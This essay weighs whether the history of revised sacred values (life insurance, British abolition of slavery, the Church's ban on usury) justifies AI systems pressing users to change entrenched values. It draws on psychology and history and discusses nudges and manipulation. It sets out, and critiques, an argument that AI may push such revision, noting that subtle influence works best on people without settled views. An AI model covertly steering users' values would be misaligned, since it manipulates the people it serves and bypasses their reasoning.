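# Past revisions of sacred values and the argument over AI-driven moral change

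## Sacred values and the argument from their past revision

In the nineteenth century, many Americans thought it wrong to insure a life. They considered it profane to put a price on a man's death, as the sociologist Viviana Zelizer recounts in *Human Values and the Market* (2010 translation). Critics called a policy a gamble on human life. Today families buy life insurance as an ordinary precaution, and *Princeton Alumni Weekly*, in a note on Zelizer's 1979 book *Morals and Markets*, calls it a widely praised way to secure a family's future.

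A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods, whatever the amount. People once treated slavery, racial limits on marriage, the restriction of marriage to a man and a woman, and the wholeness of the dead body as sacred, and many later changed their minds. This history matters in practice now that AI systems can discuss moral questions with anyone, at any length. Some people see it as a reason to let these systems push users to revise entrenched values, while others see it as a warning against engineering moral change at scale. Both sides rely on claims about how people changed their minds.

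### What makes a value sacred

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, used the term "protected value" for a value that resists trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. They traced this resistance to rules about action. People who hold such a value care about their own part in a transaction, not only its consequences. Baron and Spranca expected five other traits to accompany this resistance, and their five studies found that they did. One is insensitivity to quantity, so that destroying a small forest seems as bad as destroying a large one. Holders also see the rule as binding them personally. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of people who say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change neither the share price nor anyone else's conduct. Holders also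 feel a moral obligation, grow angry at the thought of a trade, and tend to deny, through wishful thinking, that any trade is necessary.

In economic terms, the rate at which money can substitute for the protected good is infinite. This makes preferences hard to add up. If a survey asks what people would pay to save a forest and one respondent gives an infinite value, the average is infinite too, whatever everyone else answers.

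*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" that rules out any comparison with ordinary goods. Such values need not be religious. The paper's examples include racial equality for liberals and individual autonomy for libertarians. It also notes that the definition covers what a community professes, and that its members may choose differently in practice.

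### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary one and tends to provoke outrage. A tragic trade-off is a choice between two sacred values, which people find painful but permissible. Tetlock and colleagues showed the difference with a story about Robert, a hospital manager, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. Some of their 228 participants read that Robert could spend $1,000,000 on saving Johnny or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. Others read that he had only one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another boy who was equally ill.

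On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage at Robert averaged 5.41 when he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. When he had to choose between two boys, it averaged 3.72 or 3.81, depending on which boy he saved. The time he took also mattered. Participants judged him more leniently if he had struggled over the two boys (3.18, against 4.37 for a quick decision) but more harshly if he had struggled over the money (4.48, against 3.23), even when he saved Johnny in the end. So the weighing itself is part of the offence, and anyone who opens a conversation about a sacred value by listing costs and benefits has already done something wrong in the eyes of the person who holds it.

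However, the way a trade-off is described can change which of the two kinds people take it to be. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a violation when someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic trade-off. If the story had said that the hospital's million dollars would save other children, Robert's choice would have looked tragic, even though the sum was the same.

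### How firmly people hold them

Baron and Leshner doubted that such values are as absolute as they sound, and concluded that they are "strong opinions, weakly held". In one experiment they asked people to think of a benefit great enough to justify an act that many rule out "no matter how great the benefits". Among participants who were asked to do this for half of the items, the share of those items that they protected fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for the other items hardly changed (46% to 47%). The experiment had only 63 participants across all conditions, mostly students. In an earlier experiment of theirs, the overall share fell only from 57% to 54%, a difference that chance could explain.

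Their participants had little at stake. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) questioned people with a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All the participants opposed compromise, but only some ruled it out however great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46% ruled out giving up land on any such terms, and 54% of the students ruled out compromise over Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return.

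In one of the experiments, students judged a hypothetical two-state peace deal in which Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. A third of the students, chosen at random, judged this deal alone. Another third judged the same deal with a payment from Israel of $1,000 a year to each Palestinian family for ten years. The rest judged it with a formal declaration that Israel was giving up what it believes to be its sacred right to the West Bank. The money softened opposition among students who merely had a strong preference. But students for whom the issue was sacred reported more anger and disgust at the deal with the payment than at the deal alone, and more support for violent opposition. Settlers reacted the same way when the added payment was a billion American dollars a year for a century.

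Symbolic concessions worked better, cutting the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutists by nearly half across the student experiments, although they did not make people more confident that the peace would hold. The deals were hypothetical and the responses came from a survey, so the experiments do not show how anyone would act in a real negotiation. But the same reaction appeared in three populations on both sides of a conflict. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes a related pattern among families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers, who found compensation for a bomber's family less acceptable as the amount rose from 10,000 dinars to 100,000 to a million.

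The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look. Baron and Leshner invited people to find their own exceptions, with no opponent involved, while Ginges and colleagues presented people with an opponent's offer. Perhaps people hold a value less strictly when they discover its limits themselves, and more strictly when someone offers them something to give it up. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether "outside influence" can revise a sacred value without specifying the kind of influence and who exerts it.

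### The argument in two versions

The permissive version of the argument from history has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have held sacred values that were mistaken.
2. Influence from outside, for example from campaigners, courts or acquaintances who did not share the value, helped to correct them.
3. AI systems can supply such influence.
4. Therefore AI systems may press people to revise sacred values that they hold today.

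The conclusion follows only if some of today's sacred values are also mistaken, and if the system or its makers can identify them well enough for the pressure to do more good than harm. A defender can answer that past campaigners had no such guarantee, and that few people now wish they had kept quiet. This is a good defence of speaking up, but a weaker defence of pressure by any effective means, and it leaves out the campaigners who were just as certain and turned out to be wrong.

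The cautionary version starts from the same history:

1. The changes that people now regard as moral progress had certain features. Many independent people argued for them, opponents could see who was arguing and reply, and the change took long enough for objections to surface.
2. These features gave people some protection against being led into error.
3. AI influence lacks them.
4. Therefore the history gives AI systems no licence to press for revision, and is a reason to keep them from doing so.

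The cautionary version also has a gap, because openness, plurality and delay may have been incidental to past moral revisions, or even obstacles to them. Slow change did not benefit people who remained enslaved in the meantime. A supporter of the cautionary version therefore has to show both that these features were present and that they helped people get the answer right.

Both versions speak of correction or progress, which makes a moral claim as well as a historical one. Moral progress is moral change for the better, whereas in moral drift a population's values change without any good reason that explains or supports the change. Polls and archives can show that opinion changed, and sometimes why, but whether it changed for the better is a moral judgement. People today make that judgement using values they hold as a result of the change, and they base it on cases they remember partly because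 they approve of the outcome.

### Reasons, nudges and manipulation

Much also depends on what "press" means. Persuasion by reasons gives people considerations they can examine and accept or reject, while coercion uses threats. Many kinds of influence fall between the two, including the "nudge", a term that the behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food at eye level nudges customers, because more of them will take the salad even though every other option is still available.

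Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, defines a nudge more strictly, as an influence that works through fast and shallow thinking, leaves the set of options intact, and is easy to resist. An influence is easy to resist if people can notice the pressure and check the impulse it triggers, and nothing in their circumstances makes this hard. Saghai argues that people with strong and settled preferences are likely to notice a push in the other direction. A sacred value is about as settled as a preference gets, so a nudge against one should be fairly easy to resist. People who have no view yet lack this protection, and Saghai grants that the test of easy resistance does not apply where an influence forms a preference from nothing. By that reasoning, someone who wanted to change a society's sacred values subtly would have more success with the young than with people who already hold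 those values.

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts the main accounts into three families, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each account misses clear cases. Nagging and guilt trips are manipulative, but they are seldom hidden, and nagging need not deceive anyone. Several philosophers therefore count an influence as manipulative if it involves either trickery or pressure. This definition is the most useful for judging historical campaigns, though it does not explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

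The line between honest persuasion and manipulation is unclear. Philosophers do not agree on when a nudge becomes manipulative. For example, a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, gives true information in the form most likely to win consent. Honest moral persuasion also appeals to more than reasoning. People who invoke the Golden Rule ask others to imagine how it feels to be on the receiving end, and it would be odd to call every such appeal manipulation.

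A chatbot that answers a moral question has to put some consideration first, but it does not follow that its makers may choose the order to bring users round to their own view. A common defence of nudging is that every choice comes in some frame, so choosing the frame on purpose cannot be manipulative. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man in a crowded subway car who cannot avoid bumping into people and takes advantage of this to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

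### Candidate causes

Historians and social scientists have proposed several causes for past revisions, and most cases probably involved more than one. The most obvious is argument. Its organised form, moral suasion, tries to change conduct by appealing to conscience through reasoning, testimony and campaigning. Researchers also study contact, or personal acquaintance between members of different groups, as a cause of reduced prejudice. Law can change what people do before it changes what they think. Economic interest can lead people to abandon an old scruple that has become expensive to keep, or to adopt a new one that has become cheap.

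Reframing means presenting an act as serving a value people already hold instead of violating one. Atran and Axelrod describe the case of the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, who wrote that his country had treated Israel as "taboo". He gave up that prohibition for a peace mission to Israel, which he came to regard as "truly sacred".

Cohort replacement can shift public opinion without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20% of the old and 60% of the young accept some practice, and the two groups are equal in size, so overall acceptance is 40%. If the old die and people who think like the young replace them, acceptance rises to 60%. To distinguish this from persuasion, researchers have to follow the same people, or at least the same birth years, over time.

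Life insurance shows how causes can combine. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral* stresses economics: a farmer's widow could keep running the farm, but an urban wage earner's widow had no way to replace his pay. Zelizer stresses changing attitudes to death, money and family. These explanations are compatible, since need gave families a motive to buy, and describing a policy as provision for the children let them buy it without feeling that they had put a price on the father's life.

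The premise that AI can supply "such influence" depends partly on the mix of causes behind past revisions. A chatbot can argue and reframe, but it cannot be a neighbour someone has known for years, and it does not pass laws or set wages. The more a past revision owed to contact, law, interest or the passing of generations, the weaker it is as evidence of what conversation with a machine could do.

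### Three questions for each case

If a value was only a strong preference, its revision shows little about how sacred values change. Strong opposition to giving something up is not enough to show that it was sacred. Every settler in the study by Ginges and colleagues opposed giving up land, but fewer than half ruled it out no matter what was offered in return. Better evidence is that people refused compensation, took offence at the offer, or treated a small violation as no better than a large one.

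People in the same society can disagree about which values are sacred. When Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students in the early 1990s about buying and selling body parts, votes and adoption rights, liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians were barely annoyed. A society can therefore appear to abandon a sacred value when in fact power has passed to people who never held that value sacred.

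The refusal to price human life survived the acceptance of life insurance, but it came to cover different transactions. Americans stopped objecting to life insurance, yet most of those students still thought it outrageous to put a price on a kidney or a child. *Human values and the market*, in a later printing of Zelizer's study, cites the sociologist Georg Simmel on the shift from beliefs that condoned a money value for human life, as slavery did, to the conviction that life stands above money. On this view, the end of slavery reflects the spread of a sacred value at least as much as the loss of one, so citing it to show that people can learn to hold their sacred values more loosely may get the direction of the change backwards.

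## The abolition of slavery: moral campaign or economic interest

British ships carried more than 2.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic between 1701 and 1807, over a third of everyone transported in that period (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023, *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*). Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free the people enslaved in Britain's Caribbean colonies. Historians have disputed since the 1940s how much moral argument had to do with abolition, which seems the likeliest past example of people arguing one another out of a grave moral error. Most Britons also probably did not give up a sacred value at all.

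### The campaign in Britain

The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), find that most Britons thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, yet almost nobody organised against it before the 1780s. In 1787 a group in London founded a committee to abolish the slave trade. Quakers and other Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) supplied nearly all the money and organisation. Anglicans, chiefly the organiser Thomas Clarkson and the member of Parliament William Wilberforce, led the campaign in public because they looked less threatening to the ruling class. The campaigners attacked the trade first, expecting slavery to wither without new captives.

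The committee campaigned mainly by petition. It sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788 and another 519 in 1791 and 1792. The later petitions carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the number of adult men in the country, and more people signed them than had voted for the Parliament that received them.

Campaigners also asked households to give up sugar, the most profitable plantation crop. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, considers distance the biggest obstacle the campaign faced. Plantations lay "beyond the line", where Britons expected laxer morals and did not have to see what happened. The boycott addressed this distance because people who refused sugar had accepted that buying it connected them to the plantation.

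A diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* showed 454 people packed into the hold. Clarkson wrote that it seemed to make "an instantaneous impression of horror upon all who saw it". In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes this side of the campaign as confronting people with things they already knew about and preferred to ignore.

Formerly enslaved people gave evidence too. Mother Jones' *Against All Odds* (2004) recounts how Olaudah Equiano, a former slave living in London, noticed a letter in a London newspaper in March 1783 about a court case over the slave ship *Zong*. The ship's owners wanted their insurers to pay for more than 130 Africans whom the crew had thrown overboard. Equiano took the news to the campaigner Granville Sharp, and in 1789 he published an autobiography that became one of the movement's best-known books. But Brown points out that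 abolitionists hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves, and that nearly all abolitionists expected the freed to go on working much as before.

The campaign used images designed to upset people as well as arguments, but it did so openly. The planters knew who their opponents were and could answer with pamphlets, lectures and estimates of what abolition would cost.

Most of the British public could not vote, so public support alone was not enough to end the slave trade. The House of Commons passed abolition bills in 1792 and 1793, but the House of Lords shelved them. Then war with revolutionary France made reform look dangerous, and the Commons narrowly rejected the bills that followed. By 1806, Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies, so British conservatives no longer associated abolition with French radicalism. A new government favoured abolition, and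 for the landed elite it was a smaller concession to public feeling than giving more people the vote. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807.

Slavery did not decline, and the planters did not treat enslaved people better. In 1823 abolitionists began a second campaign, for emancipation. By 1831 they had 1,300 local societies, and in 1833 they delivered more than 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures. One petition, signed by 187,000 women, was a roll almost half a mile long. The Reform Act of 1832 had given many Dissenters the vote, and they made up about a fifth of the electorate. Between 140 and 200 of the candidates who won seats that year had pledged to support emancipation. The act of 1833 freed the enslaved only after a period of forced "apprenticeship", which another round of petitions ended in 1838.

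Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the balance of power between the parties mattered most. The committed abolitionists never had a majority, but they would not compromise on their cause, and at several points one party or another needed their goodwill.

### What each side held sacred

Abolitionists talked about slavery the way people talk about a protected value. Sharp wrote that no gain, "however great", could compete with the essential rights of man. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, thought it better for the sugar islands to lie "uncultivated forever" than for slaves to work them. In 1789 a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. The movement's leaders also showed the wishful thinking that Baron and Spranca later found among holders of such values. They usually played down what each new step would cost, and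 they wrongly predicted that free workers would grow sugar as cheaply as slaves.

For many of these people, more was at stake than the rights of the enslaved. Dissenters believed in a God who punished nations, and Quakers asked in a 1783 pamphlet whether so great a sin could go unpunished. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen blamed the slave trade for the calamities of the war with France. This reframed abolition as a way to protect Britain, whose safety mattered even to Britons who were indifferent to Africans. Abolition also fitted the Dissenters' quarrel with the Church of England and the aristocracy, who excluded them from public office and in some cases owned plantations.

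The defenders are harder to classify. By the 1780s few people in Britain still defended slavery on principle. They defended property, trade and the empire, and property came closest to being sacred. Even members of Parliament with no stake in sugar feared a precedent that would let the state take legally owned property. In the American South, by contrast, defenders came to present slavery itself as right, citing the Bible and churches that had long taught that scripture permitted slaveholding.

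Most British people who changed their behaviour did not have to give up a sacred value, because they already regarded slavery as wrong, even though they also regarded it as normal. Brown compares this attitude to the way people now regard eating animals. The campaign asked them to apply a value they already professed, at some expense to themselves. Anyone who cites abolition as proof that outside pressure can loosen sacred values would have to show that it changed the minds of slaveholders, whom the campaign persuaded least.

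### Did slavery end because it stopped paying?

The classic case against the moral explanation is *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), by Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. Williams argued that profits from slavery helped to finance the Industrial Revolution. He also argued that the British West Indies fell into irreversible decline after American independence, and that an industrial Britain that no longer needed their protected, overpriced sugar got rid of the slave system. He granted that the abolitionists ran a brilliant propaganda campaign, but he did not think it decided the matter. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition", he wrote, and in 1833 it demanded emancipation. The historian David Brion Davis, reviewing the debate in The New York Review of Books in 1988, describes how widely people in the Caribbean and the former colonial world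 had come to accept this account.

Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, challenged the second claim using overseas trade statistics, the same kind of evidence Williams had used. Trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies grew sharply in both directions from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of all British overseas trade kept rising until it peaked at 21% in 1803–07, when Parliament was voting on the ban. The long decline began well after the ban. Drescher argued that Parliament had damaged a thriving business under public pressure, which is why he called the ban "econocide".

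The decline thesis still has defenders. In a 2012 exchange with Davis in The New York Review of Books, the economic historian Barbara Solow cited David Beck Ryden's research on the years just before 1807. Ryden found London warehouses full of sugar that nobody would buy, and planters begging Parliament for relief. On this reading, high output reflected protection rather than a healthy industry. Davis replied that Ryden's slump covered only a few years. He added that Drescher had shown Britain supplying a larger share of the Atlantic market for sugar and coffee in 1806 and 1807 than ever before, even though war was disrupting its exports.

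Drescher's side has the stronger argument about 1807. For 1833 the answer is less clear. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown notes that slavery had weakened in some older colonies, such as Barbados, and that by the 1820s more people were arguing that free labour would pay better. But Parliament itself had caused much of the trouble. In the 35 years after Britain stopped importing captives, sugar production in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. Williams had the order of events partly reversed, because abolition helped to cause the decline he used to explain it.

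His first claim has held up better. Heblich and colleagues tested it using the effect of winds on slave voyages. Bad winds lengthened a voyage, more captives died, and traders who lost money as a result were more likely to leave the business. Luck at sea therefore affected which parts of Britain built up slave wealth. By the 1830s, places with more slave wealth because of better winds had more manufacturing workers, more cotton mills and more valuable property. Using a model of the British economy, the economists estimated that slave wealth had raised national income by 3.5%, about a decade's growth at the time, and by more than 40% in the places most involved in slavery. This suggests that slavery sped up industrialisation without being its main cause. It also fits figures by the historians David Eltis and Stanley Engerman, reproduced in a Gresham College lecture (2023), which show that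 sugar was a large industry but one Britain could do without. In 1805 West Indian sugar added £5.4 million to the economy, compared with £10.5 million for cotton textiles and £14.7 million for iron.

### What Britain paid

After 1807, Britain used treaties, bribes and naval patrols to try to stop other countries' slave trading. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort cost Britain an average of 1.78% of its national income a year between 1808 and 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, most of them from disease. By comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid in the late twentieth century, gave about 1% of its income.

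Most of this was income that Britain gave up rather than money it spent. Patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05% of national income a year, and compensation to slaveholders 0.09%. The largest items are lost business with slave traders (0.55%) and lost exports to the West Indies (0.54%). The total therefore depends on guesses about how much these trades would have grown. It also counts the profits from a crime that Britain stopped committing as a sacrifice. But even a much smaller figure would be hard to reconcile with the view that Britain acted out of economic interest, because that interest would have led the navy to protect the slave trade.

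British willingness to pay also had a limit. For eleven years after 1835, tariffs that kept out slave-grown sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year. In 1846 Parliament equalised the duties, and imports of cheap sugar from Cuba and Brazil surged. By the end of the decade traders were shipping more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa, close to the record of the 1780s. The navy was chasing slave ships while British shoppers bought the sugar that sustained the trade. This combination looks much like Baron and Leshner's "strong opinions, weakly held".

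### Capitalism and humanitarian feeling

The history blog Mode for Caleb (2005) points out that once historians doubted that slavery had become unprofitable, they needed another explanation of how a profitable institution came to seem intolerable. The first mass movement against slavery arose in the first industrial country, which could hardly be a coincidence. Davis and another American historian, Thomas Haskell, proposed different links between industrialization and the antislavery movement.

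Davis argued in *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975) that abolitionists were sincere but that their cause also suited employers. Treating slavery as uniquely wicked made wage labour look like freedom, even in harsh factories. Nobody had to plan this, because people's position in society influences which evils they notice and which they overlook.

In a two-part article in 1985, Haskell objected that an unintended benefit does not explain why people acted. He thought the market had changed how people reason. In his account, people feel responsible for distant suffering only if they can see a familiar way to affect it. Merchants who relied on contracts learned to keep promises and to trace the consequences of their actions over long distances and many years. People with these habits could come to see slavery as something they were allowing to happen. Davis replied in 1987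 that a belief can serve the interests of a class without anyone intending it to.

Both Davis's and Haskell's explanations have some merit. Working-class radicals accused middle-class abolitionists of caring more about slaves in the Caribbean than about exploited workers at home, the blind spot Davis described. The sugar boycott fits Haskell's explanation because it gave ordinary shoppers a way to affect something far away. But the Dutch had traded across oceans for as long as the British, and Brown doubts that the Netherlands would have produced an abolition movement without British pressure. Commercial habits may have helped, but they were not enough to produce such a movement.

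*Structural Transformation and Value Change*, a recent paper that uses data on antislavery petitions, offers a less psychological explanation. Industrialisation gave power, and the ability to organise, to groups who had little money invested in the existing system and different values from the old elite. On this account, few individuals need to have changed their minds, because influence moved to people who had never depended on slavery.

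### From disapproval to action

Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) starts from the long delay between people thinking slavery was wrong and doing anything about it. Brown thinks inaction is the normal response to most wrongs and that people rarely mobilise. Many historians had assumed that once people held antislavery ideas, their action needed no further explanation.

Brown thinks the American Revolution moved British abolitionists to act. Before it, silence about slavery suited everyone in the empire except the enslaved. During the quarrel, American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters. By trading accusations to score points, both sides conceded that there was something to be blamed for. After the war, Britons who wanted to reform their empire found that opposing the slave trade earned them moral credit, the "capital" of the book's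 title. Evangelicals used it to make piety fashionable, and Quakers used it to show what set them apart. Clarkson, who was in his early twenties, wanted to make his name. Brown can think of only one abolitionist, the Quaker teacher Anthony Benezet, to whom abolition mattered more than any other purpose, but he does not regard the rest as insincere.

If this is right, persuading people that slavery was wrong was easier than organising them to end it. An AI system that convinces users that some practice is wrong brings them roughly to where most Britons stood on slavery in 1760, a generation before anyone organised a campaign against it.

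### Revolt

Enslaved people resisted everywhere, by escape, sabotage and rebellion, usually against overwhelming force. The revolt that began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas, was the first to end slavery permanently where it took place, and in 1804 the victors founded Haiti. Williams credited this revolution with a large part in abolition. According to an essay on the history site Bunk, historians still neglect it in favour of the American Revolution.

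The Haitian Revolution had conflicting effects in Britain. In the short run, fear of revolution helped conservatives block abolition. Haiti's rivals gained when it dropped out of the sugar trade, so the revolution probably contributed to the boom that Drescher measured. But it also showed what could happen in any slave colony. In 1832 Thomas Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament after Wilberforce, warned the Commons that failing to end slavery would lead to civil war in the colonies.

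At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted, and the fighting lasted into January. Militias led by planters killed hundreds of Black people, burned Methodist and Baptist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries. British Methodists and Baptists read about these attacks on their own churches in the year when many of them first voted. Revolt did not always help abolition. In Cuba, an uprising in 1844 led to harsh repression, and slavery lasted another four decades.

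The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that enslaved people's resistance challenged racist assumptions in a way that argument could not. *Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) starts from the claim that power distorts moral belief, because people who benefit from a hierarchy find reasons to think it just. American abolitionists responded with standard moral arguments, such as the Golden Rule, but these mostly failed. A slaveholder could accept the rule and reply that a person fit for slavery would want a kind master. Abstract principles did not settle who counted as an equal, and many white abolitionists shared the racist assumptions behind the slaveholder's reply. Enslaved people who fled, fought and bargained contradicted those assumptions in practice, and the powerful had to deal with them as people who made claims.

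*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) argues that this continued after emancipation. People in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to work out what free labour meant. Freed people helped to shape the answer by contesting the terms they were offered, and whites who had expected freedom to mean steady plantation work for wages were proved wrong.

Anderson's account fits slaveholding societies better than Britain, where some 60,000 people signed petitions in 1788, three years before the uprising in Saint-Domingue. The petitioners had less to lose than slaveholders did, so perhaps they had less bias to correct. But if Anderson is right about the powerful, conversation does little to correct moral errors that people profit from.

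### Twenty million pounds

The act of 1833 gave slaveholders £20 million, about £25 for each of the nearly 800,000 people it freed, and gave the freed people nothing. The government already owed more than twice the country's annual output, and officials expected to raise taxes by 4% for ten years to cover the payment.

For abolitionists, compensating slave owners was a taboo trade-off, because it meant admitting that the owners had owned something, and the movement had always denied that anyone could own a person. Most of its leaders and ordinary members opposed the payment for this reason, while working-class radicals disliked paying taxes to rich planters. Compensation passed because the upper classes still dominated Parliament, and many members who wanted emancipation were also determined to protect property. To them the bill looked more like a tragic trade-off between liberty and property,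 and compensation let them honour both.

The abolitionists objected to compensating slave owners but did not block the bill, and within a few years they were using the payment in their own arguments. When masters went on abusing their apprentices, campaigners argued that the country had been cheated, because it had paid £20 million to end slavery and slavery continued. They argued this even though they denied that anyone could sell a person's freedom.

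Ginges and colleagues found that offering money for a sacred value can harden opposition. In 1833, however, the money went to the planters, who saw slaves mainly as an asset, and they gave way. They had little choice by then, since only 12 to 19 members of the Commons still reliably took their side. Not everyone accepts that they had always been so weak, and *Capitalism and Slavery revisited* quotes the historian Michael Taylor's verdict that their lobby "was the establishment". But even if the lobby was powerful, it gave way in return for payment, so it still treated its cause as something with a price.

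### The United States and Brazil

In 1861 and 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered a similar bargain to the slave states that had stayed in the Union, with federal money in return for gradual emancipation, and their politicians refused. By the usual test, refusing compensation is a sign of a sacred value. It could also have been a business decision, because cotton was booming and owners expected slavery to last. Either way, decades of moral argument by abolitionists had failed to persuade American slaveholders. Slavery ended in 1865 after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Enslaved people hastened its end by fleeing to the Union army, and nearly 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union.

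In Brazil the slave trade ended before slavery did. By the middle of the nineteenth century, nearly 80% of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). At the peak of Britain's campaign against the trade, more than 14% of its navy's fleet was on antislavery patrol. Over the century the patrols freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil had passed an effective law against the trade. Kaufmann and Pape treat this as a success for coercion, but *Myths and Lessons of Liberal Intervention* argues that such accounts neglect the part played by the Brazilian state and by law. Slavery itself lasted in Brazil until 1888, when it was abolished without compensation to slaveholders.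 By then Brazil had its own abolition movement, and enslaved workers were leaving the plantations in large numbers.

### Was abolition likely?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which relies heavily on Brown, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition depended on the actions of particular people, including writers, politicians and enslaved rebels. He disputes the common assumption that slavery would have disappeared sooner or later in any modern economy. He gives special credit to Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who used startling public stunts to denounce slaveholding to fellow Quakers. Wyman-McCarthy notes that MacAskill and Brown mean slightly different things by contingency. MacAskill stresses the choices of activists, while Brown stresses the unusual moment after the American war that gave those choices a chance to succeed.

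Brown, going further than most historians, told 80,000 Hours that abolition was "very unlikely" given where the world stood in the eighteenth century. Slavery had existed in most known societies, no earlier movement had tried to end it everywhere, and he knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave it up because it was no longer profitable. He rejects the idea that people turn against slavery as they grow richer, since Rome was rich and had many slaves. He also doesn't think machines would have made slaves useless, because owners kept them for purposes other than farming, as servants, soldiers, status symbols and victims of sexual exploitation.

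Two things count against Brown's argument. The first is the timing of abolition. Brown admits that historians have not settled how abolition and industrialisation are connected, and that the best economic argument that abolition was likely would point to the rise of a middle class rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves. If industry was bound to produce such a class, some attack on slavery becomes easier to expect, though the new voters might have put their energy into other reforms. The second is that not every abolition was British in origin. Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, but the rebels of Saint-Domingue won their freedom while Parliament was still voting down abolition bills. Still, Britain pushed so many of the later abolitions that historians cannot treat them as independent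 cases. Brown concedes that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill's history of abolition credits moral change and leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. MacAskill's defence, taken from Brown, is that resistance by the enslaved needs no special explanation, whereas an attack on slavery by people who benefited from it does. This is a fair reason to study the Quakers but a poor reason to treat them as the main cause, because resistance by the enslaved could have contributed more to abolition even if it is easier to explain.

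MacAskill draws a practical lesson from contingency. He believes that today's values are again unusually easy to shape, but that they may later become very hard to revise, a state called value lock-in. People who see moral errors now should therefore speak up while it can still make a difference, as Lay did. But if a small group with firm convictions could turn history towards abolition, a group with worse convictions could have turned it elsewhere at a similar moment. Schliesser asks what gives MacAskill and his allies the authority to legislate for the future, and finds no answer in the book.

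## Religious authorities that changed their own doctrine

The followers of a pope or a prophet already accept that he may rule on right and wrong, which in his case answers Schliesser's question about who may legislate for others. But such leaders also claim to guard truths they did not make and cannot change. When they revise a rule, they have to explain how the new ruling agrees with the old one, or why God now commands something else.

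### Usury and the redefinition of a sin

Church councils in 1139 and 1179 condemned usury, which medieval canon lawyers defined as any profit on a loan. The judge and legal historian John Noonan (1999) traces the ban's later history in *Experience and the Development of Moral Doctrine*. The ban had the marks of a protected value. The size of the profit did not matter, and merely intending to profit was a mortal sin. The borrower's consent did not excuse the lender, because the borrower had agreed out of need, and a usurer who wanted forgiveness had to give the money back. Noonan suspects that the rule was popular in farming communities, where a lender made money whatever the weather. But in Siena in 1425, people told the preacher Bernardino that nobody could keep the rule and that the city could not exist without usury.

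In the sixteenth century theologians began to defend arrangements that worked like loans at interest but did not count as loans. In one of them, the "triple contract", an investor put 100 florins into a merchant's business as a partner, which the Church allowed because partners share the risk. The investor then paid the merchant to insure the 100 florins, and in a third contract swapped an uncertain share of the profits for a fixed 5 florins a year. Together the contracts amounted to a loan at 5%, though none of them was a loan by itself. According to *Usury Redux*, a summary of Noonan's earlier book on the subject, theologians also allowed lenders to charge for losses that a loan caused them and for profits they gave up by lending. Merchants could nearly always justify the second charge by claiming to have had another use for the money.

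Several popes issued bulls against these exceptions to the ban on interest, but the theologians who defended them prevailed. Benedict XIV repeated the ban in 1745, but by then the exceptions left little of it to enforce. In the nineteenth century Rome told confessors not to disturb penitents who admitted making money from loans. Catholics still condemn usury, but the word now means exorbitant interest.

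Noonan concludes that the lenders' experience was decisive. Merchants, bankers, governments and missionaries to China brought their difficulties to theologians who were willing to listen. But commercial pressure alone was not enough, because the citizens of Siena had applied it a century before anyone found a solution to their problem.

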